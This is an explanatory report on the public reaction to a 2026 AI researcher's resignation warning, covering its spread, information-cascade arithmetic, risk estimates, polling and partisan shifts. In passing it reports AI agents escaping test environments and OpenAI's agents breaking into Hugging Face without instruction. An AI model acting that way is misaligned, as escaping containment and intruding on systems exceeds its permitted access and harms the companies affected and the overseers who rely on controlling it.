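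Some technologists and officials dismissed Coxon's claim outright. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called it "absolutely preposterous". Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the potential harms. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that Anthropic's share sale be paused until someone had investigated the claims.

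The AI researcher Gary Marcus fits none of these camps neatly. He knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans, but he saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks and called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Sorting replies by whether they accepted the extinction warning would group him with Michael, who wanted to leave more to the market.

Several journalists complained that Coxon was vague. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without "receipts", and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing by either company. Forlini agreed that the post lacked evidence, but thought it made it easier for other employees to speak. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, so he had little wrongdoing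 to reveal. He was predicting that the race would force it to compromise. Many readers probably took the phrase "gambling with our lives" as a stronger accusation than that, and leaked emails might not settle whether his prediction is right.

### Why it spread further than earlier warnings

Coxon was at least the third researcher to publish a widely read post of this kind on leaving a leading AI company. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives view counts for both posts. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) is the source of the figures for Coxon's first post, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is the source of those for his later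 post.

| Post | Views | Reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | – |
| Sharma, February 2026 (first 48 hours) | about 1 million | about 5,000 |
| Coxon's first post (after about four days) | 167 million | 162,000 |
| Coxon's "kill us all" post (after about two days) | 24.1 million | 13,800 |

By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. On 10 September the post that mentioned extinction had about a sixth as many views as the first. Most of the views on X were therefore of the first post, which accused two companies. People who read only that post learned that Coxon had mentioned extinction from news reports or other people's posts, if at all.

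Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon attributed the post's reach to timing, pointing to incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Lichtenberg also cites anger over data centres, a sentiment that barely existed when Leike resigned and was just becoming a majority view when Sharma did. Readers who already resented AI companies over power bills would need little persuading that the companies were reckless.

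A primed audience explains the contrast with 2024 well, but it doesn't easily explain why the "Pacing the Frontier" letter drew a far smaller response than Coxon's post. AI company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed the letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, when opposition to data centres was already high. A primed audience may have been necessary, but something else must have made the difference between July and September.

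paddo attributes the post's spread to the replies. When earlier researchers resigned, their former employers mostly said nothing, but this time the head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. Axios likewise says the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it. The July letter also counts against this explanation, because its signatories were at least as senior, although they were asking for government tools rather than telling the public that it might die. Hubinger also replied so quickly that almost all the views came after his reply or at about the same time. Hourly view counts might show whether the post was already spreading quickly before he replied.

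The wording of Coxon's post probably helped it spread. Leike's complaint about safety culture concerned a company's internal priorities, and Sharma's letter was partly about leaving to write poetry, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports. Coxon said who was to blame and whose lives were at stake. Even Michael described the message as "all the fears" coming together "in one well-written tweet". But Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was also simple, and it reached a million views.

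Repost rates give a rough indication of how much a post's wording made readers want to share it. Sharma's post drew about five reposts per thousand views, and Coxon's drew about one. Repost rates often fall when a post spreads beyond people interested in its subject, and Coxon's may have been higher in the first hours. Still, the figures suggest that much of the extra reach of Coxon's post came from X's ranking software, news coverage and famous accounts, and less from readers' eagerness to share it.

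Luck may explain some of that amplification. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* story appeared 18 minutes before the thread and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. A busier news day or a slower start might have left Coxon with an audience closer in size to Leike's. With only one such post to study, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### Two kinds of cascade

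Lichtenberg also draws on research into how beliefs spread. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a fear that grows because people keep repeating it. People tend to think a danger is more likely when examples come to mind easily. Each time someone voices a fear, others find it easier to recall and therefore more plausible, and some of them repeat it, so the cycle can continue without any new evidence.

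The engineer Bryan Cantrill describes a similar reaction in The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026). As a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a computer lab full of people writing term papers and shouted that a virus was spreading. Students ejected their disks, pulled out cables, screamed and fled. The pranksters realised at once that they had done something awful, but they could not stop the panic. Cantrill's comparison fits the speed of the reaction, but it fits the cause less well, because the virus was invented and the summer's break-ins by AI agents were real.

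In an information cascade, people copy others because doing so is sensible. Suppose people see a warning one after another and each decides whether to endorse it. Suppose also that half of all warnings are true, and that each person has a private signal, such as their own reading of the evidence, which is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people decided but not those people's signals.

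1. The first person has nothing else to go on, so she follows her own signal.
2. The second person can work out the first person's signal from her decision. If his own signal agrees, he does as she did. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have endorsed the warning, the third person endorses it whatever her own signal.

The third person's choice is less obvious than the others. If the first person has endorsed a true warning, the second does so too with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. For a false warning, the figure is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Suppose the third person's own signal says the warning is false. She should then reckon the odds that it is true as:

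(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.85 ÷ 0.65) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.3

That is a chance of about 57%, so she endorses the warning against her own judgment. The fourth person knows that she would have endorsed it whatever her own judgment was, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

The first two people both endorse a false alarm in 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% of cases, and a true warning in 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%. After two endorsements, the chance that the warning is true is therefore 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 75%. It is still about 75% after a thousand endorsements, because the other 998 people added no information. If all thousand had reported their private signals instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

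A true warning can also fail, because the first two people reject it in 19.5% of cases and everyone who comes later then ignores it. Of two equally well-founded warnings, one could spread and the other be ignored because of who happened to see them first. If that happened to Sharma and Coxon, the difference in their reach is not evidence of which of them had the better case.

X differs from this model in ways that probably make cascades easier to start. Users see likes and reposts, but not the people who scrolled past. Coxon's first post had 783,000 likes by 12 September, fewer than one for every 200 views, but the like count on its own looks like overwhelming agreement.

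Endorsements also differ in how much knowledge they reflect. Crow's Instagram post gave her followers almost no information about AI, whereas Hubinger works on the problem. Borrowing a phrase from Zvi Mowshowitz, paddo calls the researchers' replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once others have done so. If so, the replies are more informative than copying would be, because each researcher had reached a view before Coxon posted. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton work at the same company and presumably discuss the same evidence, so their three endorsements provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

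### What 10% sounds like

Axios argues that Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but sounds like a safety alarm to everyone else. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe.

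Airlines can estimate crash risk from past flights and crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, accepts that experts can still analyse such a risk, but thinks a credible forecast should state its assumptions and what evidence would change it, which Hubinger's short reply did not do.

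Outsiders may understand him correctly, though. Someone who is unsure whether a plane is safe has a good reason not to board it. People inside and outside the labs may agree on the number but disagree about what to do about it, because many in the labs believe a less careful company would build the technology if they stopped.

Hubinger's number was also not especially high by the public's standards. In a June 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, half of Americans put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 above 15%. That period is much longer than Hubinger's decade, and many respondents had probably given the question little thought. Still, the survey suggests that people were shocked because the figure came from someone whose job is to prevent the outcome.

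For some listeners, a lower figure would have been enough. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or an economic collapse caused by a rogue AI hacker was too great. His list didn't include extinction, so he could treat Coxon's warning as support for a pause without accepting its most extreme claim.

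Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explains why small probabilities can carry so much weight. He uses a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance of the dangerous event, the exposure is what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how much of it the event would destroy. If 8 billion lives are exposed and the event would end all of them, a 10% hazard means an expected loss of 800 million lives. A 0.1% hazard would still mean 8 million. Benthall objects that the word "AI" is too vague to identify the hazard, and that mundane harms are far more likely. His first point is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce the danger, because a regulator has to know which systems to restrict.

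Hubinger's estimate also changed as people repeated it. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, who had offered no number. Hubinger's estimate covered the decade to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but the headline made his forecast considerably more alarming. Other headlines dropped "could", an omission that worries Davila Montenegro because it turns a possible outcome into a deadline.

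### Paid and recruited creators

People also see AI risk warnings from online creators they already follow. In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appointed the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. The center planned emotional video ads, new podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations" aimed at people who don't read about AI.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint — AI doomsday projections* reports that by 2026 several safety groups were recruiting content creators. Some of the groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly wanted people to realise that time might be short. By contrast, the article says, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Hubinger's remark about present models is compatible with that view, but such a caveat is easily lost in a one-minute video.

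The industry has its own ways of reaching the public. Technology investors and companies fund super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to limit restrictions on AI. A wave of viral warnings could make these groups' work harder. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home. OpenAI also invited influencers who had large audiences but were not AI experts on a trip called "Summer Camp". Alston mentions the trip in a comment on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that includes many AI safety campaigners. It isn't clear that OpenAI meant the trip as a reply to the warnings, since it may simply have wanted to promote its products. Alston took it as a reason for safety groups to recruit their own influencers, and praised the Frame Fellowship, a programme she thought could help them reach the public.

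Paid endorsements have an outsized effect if viewers mistake them for independent ones. In the cascade example, the first two people both endorse a false alarm 19.5% of the time. If a campaign secretly pays the first person to endorse it, that figure rises to 65%, because only the second person has to be persuaded. The same is true when a company pays for a false reassurance. Viewers who know about the payment can ignore the endorsement and rely on their own judgment, so clear labels on sponsored videos would remove much of the advantage for either side.

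## Polls taken after the September 2026 warnings

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026, and a day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. By the end of the month, they had found that majorities saw AI as a risk to humanity, thought it was developing too fast and wanted companies to slow down. These results don't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind, because most of the questions were new. On the few questions that pollsters had asked before, opinion had either barely moved or could have moved well before September.

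### Between 17% and 73%, depending on the question

In the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called the outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes all three groups as afraid, but people can call a risk moderate without fearing it, and the share is 37% if the "moderate" answers are excluded.

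Quinnipiac University published a higher figure on 30 September. In its poll, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question was about what AI "could potentially" do, so even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could be concerned. The ten-point gap between the two polls therefore doesn't show that fear grew in late September. The polls also reached people differently, since Quinnipiac interviews by phone.

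CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harm is a lower threshold, because it could mean anything from an emptied bank account to a war.

Pollsters had been asking about AI and extinction since 2023, with equally varied results. In an online Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). The table lists that result with others from before and after the warnings.

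| Date | Source | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely | 9% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
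| August 2025 | YouGov | AI is one of the likeliest causes of extinction (up to three choices) | 16% |
| October 2025 | Android Central | AI very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Humanity likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
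| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures make no sense as a trend, because they would mean that the share of people who expected AI to destroy humanity halved between October 2025 and June 2026, from 53% to 27%, and then more than doubled by mid-September. Nothing else suggests that Americans became calmer over that winter and spring. Pew's measure of general concern was 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later.

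Much of the apparent jump after June comes from differences in the answer options. The June poll counted people who thought extinction was likely, while the Politico poll reported no "likely" option. Such an option would probably have drawn the 17% who said "almost certain" and some of the 20% who said "significant", for a total between 17% and 37%. June's 27% is the midpoint of that range, so opinion may not have changed over the summer, although it could have moved several points in either direction. The June poll also covered only registered voters.

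The time frame also matters. Most of the questions in the table don't specify one, so one respondent may think of the next five years and another of the next five centuries. Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, and its figure for fifty years was more than twice its figure for ten.

Naming a specific threat can also raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In March 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but in 2023 far more had been concerned about nuclear weapons, which are a technology. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the polls, but it is more likely that many people don't think of nuclear weapons when they hear the word "technology".

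Another problem with the 53% from October 2025 is that some of those respondents may simply have found the statement about destroying humanity plausible when they read it, without considering how it fit with their other answers. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% must have said both (61 + 63 − 100). The two statements can be reconciled with effort, but many respondents probably just found each one plausible as they came to it.

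### Questions asked both before and after

Testing whether people changed their minds because of the warnings requires asking similar samples the same question before and after the warnings appeared. Quinnipiac did this with a question about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults it polled expected more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%.

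The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between them is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) = 4.7 points

The true change in the share expecting harm was therefore probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, which rules out a large shift against AI. Quinnipiac University's polls showed a big change earlier, with the share expecting harm rising by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before Coxon left the industry and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

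This test is a poor fit for the September warnings, though, because they were about catastrophe and the question was about daily life. A nurse who became convinced in September that AI might kill everyone within ten years could still say it does her more good than harm, because it saves her an hour of paperwork a day.

The warnings may also have deepened concern among people who were already worried. In March, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, so few could become newly concerned. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, a similar share (79%) were concerned, but half were very concerned, compared with 38% of all adults. If a month of headlines about AI produced a similar pattern, the share who were very concerned would rise and the total would barely change. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival, but that can't be compared with the March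 figure, which was about AI in general.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to what Coxon and Amodei were warning about. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If moderates fell between the two groups, the national figure was around 50% in September, up from 43% in June 2025.

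That would be a real increase, but the two surveys were taken 15 months apart, and other news in between included the Hugging Face break-in and the growing opposition to data centres. YouGov had already reported a rise in concern between March and June 2025. If the September warnings had frightened people of every political view, conservatives should also have been more concerned than in 2023, unless something had reassured them since.

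Some polls suggest a faster change in attitudes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings. American politics alone would not easily explain an increase in both countries. The warnings may have made people see the risks as more serious without changing what they expected from AI in their own lives.

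The warnings did not make AI a leading political issue. The share of people who told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem was the same in September as in August.

### Too fast before the warnings and after them

The best sample of the month came from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of these adults, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

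Most people already said AI was moving too quickly before the warnings. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In May, a YouGov poll for The Economist found that 71% thought so, while 27% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster (YouGov, 2026).

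The fall from 71% in May to 64% in September is more likely due to differences in the polls' samples and wording than to people being reassured by a month of talk about extinction. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which only half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned that poll, and it wants stricter rules, so it had no reason to aim for a low figure. Results before September ranged from 59% to 71%, so the AP-NORC result could reflect no change.

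People can also think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He pictured "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway. In March, before the September warnings, 51% of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they expected, and that pace could make people worry about their jobs even if they had never heard of Coxon.

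### Stop, slow down or carry on

Quinnipiac offered four views of what American AI companies should do. The most popular was to slow down, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, which offered two positions, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% said development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

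Between 30% and 48% of Americans want to halt AI development for a time, depending on whether they can choose a slowdown instead. If both polls had reached the same people, at least 18% of them would have chosen a pause in Politico's poll and something milder in Quinnipiac's (48 − 30). Quinnipiac found that 77% wanted to stop or slow development, which leaves at most 23% who gave any other answer, including no opinion. At least 8% would therefore have chosen to continue development in Politico's poll but to stop or slow it in Quinnipiac's (31 − 23).

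CBS News found the same preference for slowing AI rather than stopping it. Amodei had called for slower development without a halt to training, so on this point the public was closer to him than to campaigners for a ban. Some of that agreement may come from the vagueness of the word "slow", which could mean a six-week delay to one person and a ten-year delay to another.

Support for a pause doesn't seem to have grown much since the first warnings reached a mass audience. About half of Rethink Priorities' respondents already favoured a pause on some AI research in April 2023. The two polls worded their questions differently, and Politico's reminded people of what they might lose, which probably lowered support.

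Agreement on safety rules is much wider. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. On the vaguer question of whether the United States should establish "guardrails" for AI, 91% said it should, with 74% calling them very important. The standards question is more informative because it includes a tradeoff. But most respondents would not notice any harm to themselves from a slower AI industry, and a question that mentioned higher prices or an advantage for China might have found less support.

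President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, and AP-NORC's polling gives some idea of how much that argument would matter. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call all of these goals important, so the answers don't show what they would give up. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September, in which respondents had to choose between safety and innovation. Of these voters, 76% put safety first, 12% put innovation first and 11% were not sure.

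Most people wanted more regulation well before September. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. But only 36% of voters in the Fox News poll were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 39% in 2023, according to RealClearPolling. This may help explain why independent standards are so popular. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, combined regulation with standards in September when he called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

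Fewer people want to rule out the most powerful systems altogether. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The survey defined superintelligent AI as a system smarter than people in almost every way, including in research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

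That is a clear majority, but 28 points below the support for independent standards. Some people apparently want companies to be able to build superintelligence if it passes a safety test. Others may object to a ban on principle, or may not have thought about the subject before. Since 61% expected humans to have little or no control, and some opponents of building superintelligence must have had other reasons, a few respondents may even have expected humans to lose control and not minded.

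Mousicos suggested that these fears could affect the midterm elections the following week. Opposition to superintelligence might influence votes where candidates disagreed about it. But in the poll for Bores's organisation, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about, so it was unlikely to outweigh the other issues for most of them.

### People with AI or AI on its own

Coxon and Amodei had warned mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

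The poll came after two months of news about agents that had broken into companies without being told to, so 33% may seem low. It may still be higher than it would have been in the spring, but there is no earlier result for the same question. In late 2025, Anthropic's respondents also worried more about misuse than about AI "going rogue".

People outside the 33% who feared autonomous agents more may still take the danger of autonomous AI seriously. In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 40% (73 − 33) had that concern but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may think a person is more likely to cause the catastrophe, for example by using AI to design a virus. Others may fear both and have chosen the threat that is easier to imagine.

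The two fears are also harder to separate than the question implies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, but people had decided to test them with weak safeguards. Two respondents worried about this attack could have chosen different answers because one blamed the agents and the other blamed the company.

The distinction matters more for policy. Someone who mainly fears criminals might be satisfied if companies checked their customers and blocked dangerous requests. Those measures would do little about a system that causes harm on its own during testing, before it has any customers. Independent safety standards could cover both dangers, which may be another reason so many people support them.

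## How Republicans and Democrats changed places on AI

Between late 2024 and August 2026, Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on whether AI can be trusted. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the share of people who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest:

| | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
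| Republicans | 45% | 56% |
| All adults | about 46% | 46% |

The figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, led by Rutgers University researchers. It surveyed 4,767 adults in late 2024 and 5,154 between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The second survey overlapped with the first news of the Hugging Face break-in and ended before the September warnings. The company PureSpectrum ran the surveys online with an opt-in sample, using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers weighted the answers by those traits and by education, internet use and type of area.

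The swap is too large to be due to chance. If each party made up about a third of the sample, random variation would rarely move a party's figure by more than about 5 points, even with some allowance for weighting. An opt-in sample may well give the wrong figure for Democrats' confidence, but a similar error in both surveys would mostly cancel out in the change between them.

The two surveys questioned different people, though, and some Americans changed party in between. If Republicans without confidence in AI stopped identifying with the party, the share of Republicans with confidence would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. But departures alone could raise that share from 45% to 56% only if about a fifth of the party left, all of them people without confidence in AI. Most of the change must therefore have come from people changing their minds.

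The national figure hardly moved because it is an average of the groups:

change in total = (Democrats' share × their change) + (Republicans' share × their change) + (others' share × their change)

If Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each make up a third of the public, and confidence among everyone else doesn't change, a 12-point fall in one party and an 11-point rise in the other lower the total by only a third of a point, so the two shifts barely show in it. The two parties together averaged about 50% in both years. With equal thirds, people outside both parties must have been at about 37% or 38% to bring the total down to 46%, which is lower than either party's average over the period.

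Confidence is also only one part of opinion. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over the same period.

### Concern, extinction and company reputations

Surveys on other questions also found Democrats becoming warier of AI, while Republicans became less wary or did not change. One of the earliest is a May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos poll, described in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023). In the table below, "Democratic side" means Democrats in Pew's surveys, Biden or Harris voters in the next two polls, and liberals in YouGov's.

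| What respondents said | Date | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI could threaten humanity (Meyer) | May 2023 | 60% | 70% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
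| | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |

Pew's June 2025 survey has the best sample of these. It found similar levels of concern in the two parties, but Democrats had not overtaken Republicans. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, when only 31% of Democrats were mainly concerned. Pew ran the survey five months after Donald Trump returned to office, so the parties may have been halfway through the change that Rutgers later measured.

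The two polls of voters that seem to show a reversal used different questions. The 2023 question was whether AI could threaten humanity, and the 2026 question was how great the risk was that it could destroy humanity. The groups also differ, since some people who voted for Trump in 2024 had not done so in 2020. A change of wording would normally push both camps in the same direction, so it is a poor explanation for a 20-point reversal in the gap. It could explain part of the change if Trump voters were more willing than Biden voters to agree with an alarming statement.

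YouGov asked the same question both times, so its comparison is a better guide to whose views changed. Nearly all the change was among liberals, which suggests that the reversal on extinction is probably due more to growing fear on the left than to declining fear on the right.

Some of that gap had opened before Jacob Coxon's resignation. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In the week after Amodei's call for a slowdown, the parties were much further apart on whether AI's risks were "very serious". But Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer in the Politico poll, that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity. People who give that answer may be fatalistic about many things besides AI, and some may have been clicking at random, since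 the poll was online and opt-in.

The parties also differ in their opinion of AI in general. In an NBC News poll from February and March 2026, 20% of Democrats viewed AI positively and 56% negatively (NBC News report reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026). The figures were 26% and 48% among independents and 26% and 46% among all voters, so Republicans must have been more favourable than either group. If the two parties were similar in size, Republicans were about evenly divided, with roughly a third positive and a third negative.

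The reputations of individual companies show a similar shift. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known American brands, OpenAI's score in 2024 was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, and Axios reports that it had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 brands with a party gap of only 1 point, so Democrats must have rated it highly. The Washington Times (2026) therefore can't be right in concluding from the same poll that Democrats had almost no favourable view of AI companies.

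### Following Trump

A partisan cue can change opinion only if many voters have no settled view of the issue. A party's leader takes a clear position, and supporters hear about it. Some adopt it because they trust that the leader has thought about the matter or because they want to agree with their own side. Supporters of the other party may hear the same position and move away from it. The process can stall at any of these points, and other leaders can weaken it by disagreeing in public.

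Voters' opinions of AI were unsettled enough to shift. In the NBC poll, 28% of voters gave neither a positive nor a negative view of AI, compared with 6% for Trump, according to figures in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026). Few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues, and people have little reason to study a subject that won't decide their vote.

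Trump cut federal oversight of AI and signed an executive order restricting state AI laws. Fortune reported that in March 2026 he chose Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle for a technology advisory council. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, calls his approach "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that in mid-September he raged online against "doomers".

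In 2025, however, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After Coxon's post, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called AI's risks frightening. Republicans who wanted strict rules for AI could therefore find prominent people in their party who agreed.

Many Republicans don't seem to have heard Trump's message. In *Trump and AI*, the September poll of likely voters, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation before safety, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. While 77% approved of him as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the rest had no opinion of it, and only 18% disapproved. Voters who hadn't heard his message couldn't have been following it, although they might still have picked up a general sense that their side was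 now friendly to AI.

Trump dismisses the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk of it. In the September poll, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. If loyalty to Trump were driving opinion, his most committed supporters should view AI much more favourably than Republicans overall, but the difference is small. Fox News (2026) found in April that 57% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, compared with 53% of all Republicans.

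Anthropic is a more specific test case. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. If Republicans had simply become more favorable to AI, we would expect them to have rated Anthropic higher than Democrats did, as they did OpenAI. They didn't, which suggests that Trump's quarrel with the company either reduced its Republican support or increased its Democratic support. However, the ranking included Anthropic for the first time that year, so its party gap before the quarrel is unknown. OpenAI fits this explanation less well, because Republicans rated it 12 points higher than Democrats did even though Trump had left Sam Altman off his advisory council.

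Cues from party leaders also explain the Democrats' shift less easily than the Republicans'. Democratic leaders, whom Rothschild describes as "all over the map", had no common position for their voters to adopt. Democratic voters may instead have reacted against Trump, or against Musk, whom most of them had come to dislike. Either reaction would fit the 12-point fall in their confidence.

### The president's party has more confidence

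A simpler explanation, which doesn't require voters to know what Trump thinks about AI, is that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party runs the government that oversees it. In late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI. In August 2026, when Trump was president, 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats did.

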